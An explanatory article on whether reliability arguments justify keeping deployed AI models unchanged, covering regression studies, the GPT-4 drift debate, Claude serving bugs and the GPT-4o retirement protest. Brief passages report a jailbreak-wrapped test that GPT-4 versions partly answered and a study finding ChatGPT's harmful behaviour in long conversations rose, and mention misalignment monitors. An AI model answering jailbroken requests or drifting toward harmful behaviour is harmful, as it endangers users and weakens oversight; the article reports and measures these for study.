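# Reliability as an argument against changing, retraining or retiring AI systems

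## What can change in a deployed AI system, and what does reliability mean?

A deployed AI system is one that people outside the company that built it use, either directly or through other software. After release, its provider can still correct faults, retrain it, replace it with a successor or withdraw it. People who depend on the system often object, usually on the grounds that it works reliably and a change may break what they have built on it. The same objection comes up with chatbots, industrial control software and military systems. It can be a good reason to prepare a change carefully, but people sometimes treat it as a reason never to make the change.

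A deployed AI system can change while its model name stays the same. On 22 September 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two models that accept images as well as text. Three days later, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company fixed a bug that had degraded both models' understanding of images. The bug was in image encoding, the step that turns a picture into numbers a model can process. OpenAI kept the model names and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations, meaning their own tests of the model's answers.

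Suppose that one of those customers reads utility meters from photographs. (The bug was real, but this firm is hypothetical.) Its engineers notice that the model tends to read the last digit too low, so they add an instruction to round up to the prompt, the written instructions that go with each photograph. The bills are then correct. When the provider fixes the bug, the model reads the digit correctly but still rounds up, so the bills are too high. The provider's correction has made the firm's product less accurate. The bug lasted only three days, which is a short time to build such a workaround, but plenty of firms might have built one if it had lasted a year.

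### The parts that can change

What users call "the model" is a stack of parts, and a provider can alter most of them separately.

- The weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and retraining changes them. In October 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, under the same name, with training to detect signs of emotional distress more accurately, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.
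- The system prompt is a standing set of instructions that the provider places ahead of whatever the user types. OpenAI changed it for GPT-5.2 Instant on 22 January 2026 to make the default personality more conversational.
- Settings govern such things as how long a model reasons before answering. In January 2026 OpenAI shortened two of the thinking times for GPT-5.2 Thinking and cut a third, "Extended", by mistake. It restored that one on 4 February.
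- Filters and monitors check what goes into and comes out of a model. With GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI introduced monitoring for misaligned behaviour that can stop a conversation for review.
- Routing decides which model handles a request. OpenAI has used a router to send the parts of a ChatGPT conversation that show acute distress to a different model from the one handling the rest.
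- Serving software runs the model on the provider's machines. In August and September 2025 three overlapping bugs at this level degraded the answers of Claude, the model family of the AI company Anthropic. InfoQ (2025) reported that one of them, a routing error, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour.
- Access can end altogether. On 11 March 2026 OpenAI removed the GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT, and conversations that people had begun with them continued automatically on newer ones.

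Changes outside a model's weights can make a deployed system worse. In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained that its quality had dropped. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the product around the model. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because long waits made the program look frozen. On 26 March, it shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions idle for over an hour, but a bug cleared it again at every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. On 16 April, it added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of replies. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm from that line, but a broader set of tests later included one on which it lowered scores by 3%.

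Both sides can cite this episode as evidence. Three well-meant changes made a working tool worse, which is what people who resist updates fear. But another change fixed each problem, and a customer who could freeze Claude Code on 27 March would have kept the bug.

### Snapshots, aliases, deprecation and retirement

Providers give customers some protection from unexpected changes through the names of models. A snapshot is a fixed version that customers can request by a name that often includes a date. An alias is a name that the provider can point to a newer version without the customer changing anything. `claude-sonnet-4-6` is a snapshot even though its name has no date. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* describes as a common misconception the belief that such names point to the newest model. OpenAI's `chat-latest` is an alias. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI pointed it to the latest model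 in ChatGPT, while recommending other models for products already in service.

OpenAI explained in 2023 that snapshots let customers keep using an old version of a model, because a new version may do worse on some tasks even though it improves on most measures. A user quotes this explanation in the forum thread *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*.

Companies eventually withdraw model snapshots. Deprecation is the announcement that a model will be withdrawn on a stated date. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI gave notice that two snapshots of GPT-4o, a model from 2024, would shut down on 14 January 2027; they still work until then. Companies differ in how much notice they promise. Retirement is the withdrawal itself, which usually ends access. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was retired on 30 November 2026, and requests to it now fail. Anthropic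 has committed to preserving model weights for the long term, so retiring a model doesn't have to mean deleting it. The company also kept Claude Opus 3 available to paying subscribers after formally retiring it.

A snapshot also fixes less than customers may suppose. Anthropic keeps the weights constant under a given name, but may change the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic, which uses the model's probabilities to pick each next piece of text. Anthropic says that if a stable model starts to behave differently, the most likely cause is an update to these components. OpenAI's 2023 wording went further and ruled out any change that would affect a pinned model's outputs. Taken literally, that would forbid even a repair like the image fix.

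### Reliable, predictable, familiar

In engineering, reliability means continuity of correct service. Predictability means that users can foresee what a system will do, whether or not it is right. A system that gives the same wrong answer every day is predictable on that question but has no reliability to lose. Familiarity is a fact about the users, who have grown used to the system's tone and habits.

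*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for consistency that shows how an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by taking actions) can be predictable without being correct. The agent is run several times on the same task, and the share of successes is recorded as *p*. Its consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)², and its overall score is the average across tasks. On a given task, an agent scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. If an update takes an agent from never succeeding at a task to succeeding four times in five, its consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0.36, so anyone who cared only about consistency would have to count the update as a loss.

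Rabanser and colleagues deliberately separate the measure from accuracy, but they still value consistency. They would rather have a system whose failures people can anticipate than one whose failures are rare but impossible to foresee, a principle they draw from aviation and nuclear power. The meter-reading firm's experience partly supports this, because it could correct for a digit that always came out low but could not have corrected for random errors. However, the principle only helps when someone knows about the failure and guards against it, and a household that receives a wrong bill each month gains nothing from the error being regular.

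They also tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, much less than accuracy had. So a customer has some reason to doubt that a newer model will be more dependable.

Requests for stability tend to mix these things together. In the OpenAI forum thread *Feature Request*, one user wants a dated snapshot so that the model's behaviour will not change after research results based on it are published. This is a reasonable need for predictability, since a researcher can study a faulty model as well as a good one if it doesn't change. Another user reports that, after much trial and error, one version worked best for the task and its sibling could not match it. The reason may be reliability, or it may be that the prompt became tailored to one model's quirks, and the user would have to test to find out.

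Familiarity is the weakest of the three as an argument, because people can miss a system's old tone of voice even when its answers are just as accurate. It is still useful as evidence, because people who know a tool well may notice damage that tests don't detect. For example, users who complained about Claude Code were right, even though neither Anthropic's internal use nor its evaluations initially reproduced the problem.

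In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) require any claim that a system is reliable to include a definition of failure, a description of the conditions of use, and documented evidence. The evidence holds only while those conditions stay materially the same. If the model, the prompt or a connected tool changes, engineers must retest whatever the change affects. This supports customers who are cautious about updates, since an update invalidates some of the evidence that the system works. But leaving a model alone doesn't guarantee that the evidence stays valid. New kinds of users, or new documents in the database the model searches, can invalidate it even if the weights don't change.

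### Maintainability as part of dependability

Engineers use "dependability" as a broader term than reliability. The standard account, *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), defines it as the ability to deliver service that users can justifiably trust, and divides it into five attributes. The right-hand column below applies each attribute to a deployed AI model.

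| Attribute | Definition | In a deployed AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Readiness for correct service | The model responds when users send requests |
| Reliability | Continuity of correct service | It goes on answering correctly over time |
| Safety | Absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment | Its mistakes do not cause disasters |
| Integrity | Absence of improper alterations | Nobody tampers with its weights or prompts |
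| Maintainability | Ability to undergo modifications and repairs | The provider can patch, retrain or replace it |

Avizienis and colleagues write that applications generally require availability, integrity and maintainability, in varying degrees, whereas reliability may or may not be necessary. They define maintenance as every modification during the system's period of use, so it includes adapting and extending a system as well as repairing it. Integrity also requires allowing some changes, because they count actions that prevent correct upgrades of information as improper alterations.

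A person who opposes all change is therefore defending, at most, today's reliability, while sacrificing maintainability, which is also part of dependability. In time they put reliability at risk too, because a fault that nobody is allowed to repair keeps causing failures.

The argument has limits. An operator can keep a system maintainable without changing it every week. Maintenance is itself a form of development, as Avizienis and colleagues point out, and it can introduce new faults, as the Claude Code changes did. Some systems have to work without repair, and their example is the hardware of a deep space probe. Engineers have to make such hardware fault-tolerant before launch, which is an expensive way to avoid later changes and one that few chatbot users have paid for.

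People can also reasonably disagree about what "correct" means. Avizienis and colleagues judge a system's service against its function, meaning what the system is for, and not only against its written specification. A system can meet its specification exactly and still fail its users because the specification is wrong. Users who insist that the old version was the correct one may therefore have a good argument, particularly if nobody wrote down what the product was for.

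Their account of dependence fits the meter-reading firm closely. One system depends on another to the extent that the second affects the dependability of the first, and trust is dependence that somebody has accepted, perhaps in a contract, without thinking, or because there was no alternative. When the supplier's system is not dependable enough, they list three remedies, which do not include keeping it exactly as it is: improve it, depend on it less, or add a way to tolerate its failures. To tolerate failures, for example, the firm could compare each reading with the previous month's, which would catch both the original bug and the side effects of its repair.

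### Three appeals against three acts

People who object to changing a deployed system make one or more of three arguments. The argument from stability is that the system works now and any change may break it, a risk that researchers have measured for model updates. The argument from predictability is that users must know in advance what the system will do, so even an improvement can upset them if it is unannounced. The argument from dependent users is that people have arranged their work, research or private lives around the system, and losing it would hurt them no matter how good the replacement is. Anthropic accepts part of this last argument, and lists among the downsides of retiring models that users must give up models they value and that researchers lose access for comparative studies.

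People appeal to reliability to argue against patching, which corrects a limited fault; retraining, which alters the weights and can change behaviour far removed from the fault that prompted it; and retiring, which ends access. The argument from maintainability supports patching most strongly. It gives weaker support to retiring, because a withdrawn model leaves its users with nothing to maintain, and a provider that retires a model to free computing capacity for newer ones is not repairing anything. The argument that users depend on a system is strongest against retiring it and weakest against a patch that leaves the service running.

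For the meter-reading firm, all three appeals support asking for a warning before the fix and enough time to rewrite one line of a prompt. They don't support keeping the bug permanently. While the fix is delayed, every other customer who sends images also keeps getting worse answers.

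## How often do model updates break what worked before?

The meter-reading firm's update improved the model but made some previously correct bills wrong. Researchers use the term "negative flip" for a case that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. A positive flip is the reverse, and accuracy rises whenever an update produces more positive flips than negative ones.

Suppose a customer keeps 1,000 test cases, and the old version gets 900 right while the new one gets 930. Accuracy has risen by 3 percentage points, but a case-by-case comparison shows that the update fixed 70 cases and broke 40 that used to work.

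Researchers turn those 40 cases into a "negative flip rate" in two ways, which are easy to confuse:

- Negative flips divided by all cases: 40 / 1,000 = 4.0%. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, use this rate for software that labels images.
- Negative flips divided by the cases the old version got right: 40 / 900 = 4.4%. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, use this one for language models.

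The two rates are close here because the old version was accurate. If it had got only 250 cases right, 40 negative flips would still be 4.0% of all cases but 16% of the cases that used to work. Customers build on the cases that work, so the rate over past successes is closer to what they experience.

The accuracy scores alone don't determine either rate. With scores of 900 and 930, the number of broken cases could be anything from 0 to 70, because the new version makes 70 mistakes and any of them might fall on a case that the old version handled. If the two versions' mistakes were unrelated, about 63 cases would break (90% of 70). Yan and colleagues divide the actual number by this expected number to get a relative rate, which in the example is 40 / 63, or 63%. They measured a relative rate of about 30% for two image models of the same design, trained separately on the same pictures. Related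 models share many of their mistakes, so replacing one with another breaks fewer cases than it would if their mistakes were unrelated.

Replacing a model can break cases that worked before even when the new model is no more accurate. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of an image model that differed only in the random weights from which training began. Each labelled 78.3% of the test images correctly, but they disagreed on 10.4% of them. If the disagreements split evenly, as Yan and colleagues assume, a company that swapped one copy for the other would break 5.2% of its cases and gain no accuracy. This supports people who are wary of retraining in particular, since training a model again from scratch changes which mistakes it makes even if the engineers intend no change. Yan and colleagues say companies seldom updated their image models because of this risk. They designed a training method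 that reduces these new errors, and Sheng and Lu looked for ways to predict them.

### Telling breakage from chance

A language model may answer the same question differently on two tries, so a right answer followed by a wrong one may be due to chance. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked small open models 2,000 exam questions ten times each, before and after an update. From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, the average score rose by 1.6 points. Most questions showed no reliable change, and more than half were useless for the comparison because the models got them right, or wrong, almost every time. Among the rest, the newer model did better on 34% and worse on 28%. A single run per question would have missed 42% of the questions that had reliably changed and wrongly flagged 25% of those that had not.

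Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, applied the same idea, with more runs, to three commercial OpenAI models. They compared three upgrades: GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, and GPT-5.4 directly to GPT-5.6 Sol. They changed only the model name in the request. The 900 test items came from three public benchmarks: 500 graduate-level knowledge questions from SuperGPQA, 100 olympiad problems from Omni-MATH hard, and all 300 tasks in IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. Each model answered each item 50 times between 30 July and 13 August 2026, for a total of 135,000 answers.

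Xu and Wu count an item as reliably changed only if it meets two conditions. First, the difference between the old and new models' results, over 50 runs each, must be too large to put down to luck under Fisher's exact test, with a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among flagged items to 5%. Second, the share of correct answers must change by at least 20 percentage points. An item that the old model got right in 45 runs and the new one in 30 would normally count as regressed, but a fall from 45 to 40 would not, because it is only 10 points.

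The researchers then tested whether their procedure would find changes by chance. For each item, they pooled the 100 results from the two models, split them at random into two groups of 50, and classified the item again as if each group had come from a different model. They repeated this 1,000 times. In each of the nine comparisons, at least 95% of the random splits produced no reliably changed items, whereas the real data showed reliable change in 12% to 24% of items.

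| Upgrade | Benchmark | Change in average score (points) | Items reliably improved | Items reliably regressed | Items practically unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% | 77.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Omni-MATH hard | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% | 59.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.5 to Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% | 80.4% |
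| GPT-5.5 to Sol | Omni-MATH hard | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% | 67.0% |
| GPT-5.5 to Sol | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% | 57.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to Sol | SuperGPQA | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 to Sol | Omni-MATH hard | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to Sol | IFBench | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% | 54.3% |

(The remaining items in each row were too uncertain to classify.)

Every upgrade caused some items to regress on every benchmark. In the six comparisons where the average rose, between 4.4% and 8.3% of items regressed. The largest average gain was 7.3 points, in mathematics, where 6.0% of items regressed. The highest of these regression rates, 8.3%, was on IFBench, where the average rose by only 1.9 points. When Xu and Wu raised the threshold for a regression from a shift of 20 points to 25, at least 3% of items still regressed in every comparison.

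Across the nine comparisons, 255 items improved and 202 regressed, so these results don't make a general case for staying on the old model. Some items improved even where the average fell. For example, 10.7% of IFBench items improved in the move from GPT-5.4 to Sol, even though the overall score fell by 2.0 points. But a customer who moved from GPT-5.5 to Sol, assuming the newer model was better, would have gotten lower scores on two of the three benchmarks.

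An update's effect also varies by subject. GPT-5.5 did better than GPT-5.4 on SuperGPQA as a whole but scored 3.2 points lower on the benchmark's 57 medical questions. Sol then scored 6.2 points higher than GPT-5.5 on those questions. A firm with a medical product might have had good reason to skip GPT-5.5 and then upgrade to Sol.

Such a firm would have trouble detecting any of this by running an ordinary test suite once. Xu and Wu picked one run per item at random from each model and compared the results with their full classification. The single runs showed a right answer turning wrong in only 87 of the 202 reliable regressions. They also showed this change on 88 items that had not reliably regressed, 8 of which had improved. So a single run before and after an update is weak evidence of whether the update did damage, whether it turns up a few new failures or none.

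### Wrong answers and wrong formats

Some of the breakage is in the format of answers more than their content. The software that grades IFBench has a strict setting and a loose one, which ignores a fixed set of superficial format differences. Sol scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 on the strict setting, but the difference was only 0.04 points on the loose one. Out of 15,000 answers from each model, the number that failed only on format rose from 771 for GPT-5.5 to 1,352 for Sol, which accounts for almost the entire decline.

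A person will hardly notice a stray symbol around a reply, but a program that expects an exact format may reject it. Xu and Wu rightly count that as a real failure for a customer who runs such a program. It is often easy to repair, though, because a few lines of code can strip the symbol out. People who cite regressions as a reason to keep an old model should therefore say how many would remain after small fixes to their own code.

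The percentages also come from questions on which the models' results were unusually likely to change. To find items where the models could still improve or get worse, Xu and Wu screened eleven benchmarks and rejected those where the models were nearly always right or nearly always wrong. On MMLU-Pro, a widely used knowledge test, only 2 of the 30 items they sampled left enough room for change. A customer whose requests a model almost never gets wrong will probably see fewer flips than the table suggests.

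Nobody can estimate business losses from a benchmark either, because it gives each item equal weight. An update that makes a model fail one olympiad problem may not harm any customer. But the meter-reading firm sends the same instructions with every photograph, so a single change in how the model follows them could make all of its bills wrong. To estimate its losses, the firm would have to test the updated model on its own photographs and know how much a wrong bill costs.

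### When the prompt stays the same and the model changes

*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) studies a task closer to a real customer's. People who build search engines need to know how relevant a passage is to a query. Human assessors used to grade this, and language models now do some of the grading, following prompts that take effort to write and check. Yu and colleagues kept two such prompts fixed while they moved through successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama, and compared each model's grades, from 0 to 3, with human grades from two collections dated 2019 and 2020.

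One of the prompts, UMBRELA, guides the model to a grade in a single step. With the other, EXAM, the model rates how well the passage answers each of a list of questions about the query, and those ratings determine the grade. For each family, the oldest model wrote the questions and all later versions used the same list, so any change in the grades came from the grading.

Whether the move from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini helped or hurt depended on the prompt. With UMBRELA, the share of grades that exactly matched the human ones fell from 56% to 36% on the 2019 collection and from 60% to 39% on the 2020 one. With EXAM, it rose from 39% to 45% on the 2019 collection and from 50% to 51% on the 2020 one.

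Yu and colleagues report 28.0% negative flips under UMBRELA and describe this as a share of the old model's correct grades. Their accuracy figures show that it must be a share of all grades. The old model was right about 58% of the time, so losing 28% of its correct grades would have lowered accuracy by at most about 16 points, but accuracy fell by more than 20. The update therefore turned nearly half of the old model's correct grades into wrong ones. The choice between the two formulas matters because the same damage can appear as 28% or almost 50%.

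However, GPT-5 Mini may not be worse than GPT-4o Mini at recognising relevance. The correlation with human grades fell only from 0.550 to 0.544 on the 2020 collection, and somewhat more, from 0.609 to 0.557, on the 2019 collection. A judge who became stricter but still ranked passages in much the same order would have many fewer exact matches with the human grades but a similar correlation. If that is what happened, a revised prompt might recover most of the loss, but Yu and colleagues did not test this because they kept the prompts fixed.

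The researchers used Gemini 3.8 Flash to sort thousands of regressions among the Gemini Flash models by cause, and checked 50 by hand. With UMBRELA, the most common cause, at 31%, was that the newer model focused on one detail of a passage and overlooked the rest. With EXAM, a third of the regressions occurred because the newer model judged slightly relevant passages irrelevant. In another 18%, the model reasoned correctly about the passage but gave a grade that contradicted its reasoning.

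Small updates usually caused fewer regressions. From Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash, only 2.3% of UMBRELA grades regressed. Some of those regressions may be noise, because Yu and colleagues graded each passage once per model in the main experiment. When they ran the Gemini models three times on the 2019 collection, the average scores barely changed, but individual grades can change in both directions without moving the average.

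Going back to an older version also breaks things. When Llama 3.1 replaced Llama 3, the number of UMBRELA's grades that matched the human grades rose by more than half, although 6.7% of all grades stopped matching. If a customer then returned to Llama 3, 21.8% of all grades would stop matching. Yu and colleagues present this as a warning to anyone considering older models because they are cheaper.

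The imbalance arises because every positive flip in an upgrade becomes a negative flip when the customer reverses it. In the 1,000-case example, a rollback would restore the 40 cases that the update broke but lose the 70 that it fixed. Likewise, a customer who used UMBRELA with GPT-5 Mini would gain a lot by returning to GPT-4o Mini. Customers who have rebuilt their work around the new version have the most to lose from a rollback, because they now depend on its successes too.

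### GPT-4 in 2023

Public argument over such changes grew quickly in the summer of 2023, when many users had become convinced that GPT-4 was getting worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, and seemed to prove the users right. GPT-4's accuracy at telling whether a number is prime fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, and the share of its programs that ran without edits fell from 52% to 10%.

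*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a critique of the study's first version, argues that readers had confused behaviour with capability. A model acquires its capabilities in a long, expensive first stage of training, which its maker does not repeat for each update. Cheaper fine-tuning afterwards shapes how the model responds, and can bring out or suppress a capability. On this view, the study showed that GPT-4's behaviour had changed, but not that the model had lost a capability.

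The critique makes a good case about the programs. The update had improved GPT-4's programming, but the model had also begun to wrap its code in formatting marks that display it neatly in a chat window and stop it from running. The later version of the study, which includes the figures above, reports that once Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, 70% of the June programs passed their tests, against 52% in March.

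The evidence on prime numbers is less clear. At first Chen and colleagues tested only primes, so a model that always answered "prime" would have got full marks. When the critics tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, the March version called nearly all of them prime and the June version called nearly all of them composite, and the critics concluded that neither could do the task. The fall from 84.0% to 51.1% comes from a later test, in which Chen and colleagues used equal numbers of primes and composites. The results may differ because the critics left out composites with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, and most random composites have a small factor that is easy to spot. It seems that the March version could recognise these easy composites, and that the June version, which skipped the step-by-step working it had been told to do, no longer did.

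The critics concede that the distinction doesn't much help a user whose prompts have stopped working, because a product can break either way. It is more useful for choosing a remedy. If only the model's behavior has changed, the customer can often adjust the prompt or the surrounding code, and mainly needs time to do so. If the model has lost an ability, rewording the prompt won't restore it, and the customer has a much stronger reason to ask for continued access to the old version.

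Some of the changes were also improvements that a frozen model would have missed. Chen and colleagues took 100 questions that GPT-4 was not supposed to answer and wrapped them in a popular jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards. The March version answered 78% of them directly and the June version 31%. In another test, a program that used GPT-4 to look up facts in Wikipedia went from 1.2% correct with the March version to 37.8% with the June version, partly because the March version did not keep to the format the program required.

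Between the March and June versions of GPT-4, the score on questions from the US medical licensing exam fell only from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of the answers changed. Chen and colleagues concluded that the June version had corrected some old errors and made new ones, and Xu and Wu later measured the same pattern with many more runs. Part of any such difference is due to chance. When Chen and colleagues gave the same version of GPT-3.5 an opinion survey twice, 2.8% of its answers differed for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, compared with 27% between the two versions.

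### Changed behaviour under an unchanged name

Chen and colleagues compared dated snapshots, so a customer could have avoided the June changes for a while by requesting the March snapshot. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 through an alias twice, two months apart. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. The same paper cautions that none of the studies it reviews, including these two, reports how small a change its measurements could detect.

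Three serving bugs affected Anthropic's customers in August and September 2025, even when the name of the model they used stayed the same. According to *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's log of the incident, one bug degraded a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4's answers from 5 August to 4 September, and its effect grew from 29 August. Another affected some answers from Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 3.5 between 26 August and 5 September, and Anthropic later found that it had also affected Claude Opus 3.

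InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) explains that, besides the routing error, a wrong setting on some servers corrupted the output of Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 for several days. A hidden fault in a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for a chip, affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and each kind needs its own adjustments. Two customers who send the same request to the same model may therefore be using different hardware and software, and a fault may affect only one of them.

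Many users suspected that Anthropic had cut quality to save money. The company denied it and said it never reduces quality because of demand or server load. In *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes a passage of the company's technical account, in which it says its own tests missed the problem. The test scores held up because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the conversations in which users had noticed something wrong. Detailed reports from users helped the company find the bugs.

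According to Anthropic, the Claude Code faults of spring 2026 did not affect customers who called the same models directly from their own software, but the serving bugs of 2025 did. Those bugs also degraded answers for customers who had stayed with an older model, such as Haiku 3.5, for stability. These customers needed Anthropic to change the system again to get their old service back.

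## Why did users fight the retirement of GPT-4o?

GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT from May 2024 until August 2025, so users had more than a year to get used to it. When OpenAI withdrew it, thousands protested, many under the hashtag #keep4o, and some described the loss as the death of a friend. Benchmarks measure little of what these users missed. In *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, Willison (2025) admitted not knowing how to test a model for emotional nuance.

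### Two withdrawals in six months

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, the day it released GPT-5. According to Willison, there was no deprecation period. GPT-4o and several other models disappeared from each account as soon as it received GPT-5, and old conversations opened in the nearest GPT-5 equivalent. OpenAI wanted to spare users a confusing list of models, which had left many of them on GPT-4o simply because it was the default. Developers could still use GPT-4o through the API.

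The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to bring GPT-4o back for subscribers and to watch how much they used it before deciding how long to support it. By 12 August every paying user could choose it again, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future withdrawal. According to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, Altman also said that suddenly withdrawing models people depended on in their work had been a mistake.

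The next dispute was over ChatGPT switching subscribers who had chosen GPT-4o to another model. On 2 September, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), OpenAI announced that it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. In its tests, reasoning models had followed safety guidelines more consistently. Later that month users noticed ChatGPT switching models mid-conversation, and on 27 September Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that OpenAI was testing such a system.

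In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Turley said that the system switched models message by message and that ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked. He described the trigger as "sensitive and emotional topics", a category the news site The Decoder pointed out is much broader than acute distress. Users could not turn the switching off, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*.

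On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and it did. Business and education customers have until 3 April to use it inside custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that a customer has set up for a particular purpose, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. A petition to bring the model back had almost 21,000 signatures soon after the shutdown, according to TechRadar's *'I'm grieving'*.

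In its January notice, OpenAI (2026) said it had restored GPT-4o the previous August because some subscribers needed more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It said their feedback had since shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that users could now adjust ChatGPT's tone. It added that most usage had moved to GPT-5.2, that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that retiring it would let the company focus on the models most people use. OpenAI did not cite safety as a reason, although it had said shortly before the first withdrawal that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency.

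The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) rejects OpenAI's 0.1% figure. It argues that OpenAI divided by all of its roughly 800 million users, most of whom had free accounts and could not choose GPT-4o. If so, the share among paying users must have been higher, and 0.1% of 800 million is still 800,000 people. A daily count also misses anyone who used the model once a week. OpenAI's notice does not give the share among paying users, which would have been more informative.

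### What users stood to lose

Some users had built their work around GPT-4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) describes people who had spent a long time learning the model's quirks, refining their prompts and designing routines around its output. One of them used GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business and called its removal without notice a huge blow. Yu and colleagues found that a prompt that suits one model can do much worse on its successor, so such complaints are plausible even if GPT-5 was the better model overall. When GPT-4o was removed in August 2025, users had no time to rework their prompts.

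Others came to rely on the model for support, often without planning to. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,506 of the most popular posts in a Reddit forum for people with AI companions and found that many of these relationships began while people were using a chatbot for something else. Members reported less loneliness and better mental health, though some also admitted to emotional dependence. Grief over model updates was one of the forum's six main themes. The Decoder reported that neurodivergent users had relied on ChatGPT to organise their thoughts and manage daily problems, and found it harder to use once its behaviour became less stable.

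In the campaigners' own survey of 604 people, 47% of respondents who used GPT-4o as an accessibility aid said that their therapists viewed this use positively, and none reported a negative view. Campaigners ran the survey during the dispute, and people who had benefited from the model had the most reason to answer, so the survey is better evidence that such users exist than of how common they are.

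Many users also denied that OpenAI had offered them a real replacement. The people interviewed for *Large Language Lovers* (2026) said that GPT-5 lacked GPT-4o's sense of humour and spontaneity, and that Claude was nice but less spontaneous. OpenAI later added controls for warmth, which may have helped some users but could not satisfy those who thought their companion was inseparable from one model. One user in Lai's sample wrote of a companion called Rui that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui". By contrast, when a companion app called Soulmate closed, many of its users tried to recreate their companions on other services.

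The complaint that users got too little notice is the easiest to verify. OpenAI gave no notice when it first withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025. It then promised plenty, but gave 15 days before the second withdrawal. Platformer had argued after the first withdrawal that people deserve at least several months' notice, unless a model might cause catastrophic harm. Business customers who used GPT-4o in their custom GPTs kept it seven weeks longer than individual subscribers. OpenAI was still running the model for those customers, so it could probably have given some subscribers longer too.

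Finally, users had no say in any of these decisions. Subscribers had paid for a service that let them choose among models, and OpenAI first removed that choice and later overrode it in some conversations. Even subscribers who would have been happy with GPT-5 had reason to object.

### Two studies of the protest

Lai collected the 1,482 public English-language posts on X that carried the hashtag between 6 and 14 August 2025. They came from 381 accounts, and two researchers coded them all by hand. About 13% expressed practical dependence on GPT-4o, about 27% expressed attachment to it, and 6% expressed both. More than half expressed neither. The two categories are not fully distinct, because Lai's codebook counts "parasocial bonding", a one-sided emotional connection, as practical dependence.

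Lai also examined why private disappointment turned into collective protest. Lai used lists of words and phrases to search the posts for language about lost choice and for two kinds of protest, one about rights, consent and a voice in decisions, and the other about grief and betrayal. Protest about rights appeared in 27.7% of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice in any form and in 14.9% of the rest, a risk ratio of 1.85 (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.68). For posts with explicit or coercive language about lost choice, the ratio was 2.05 (1.42 to 2.97). Lai found no statistically significant link between lost choice and expressions of grief or betrayal.

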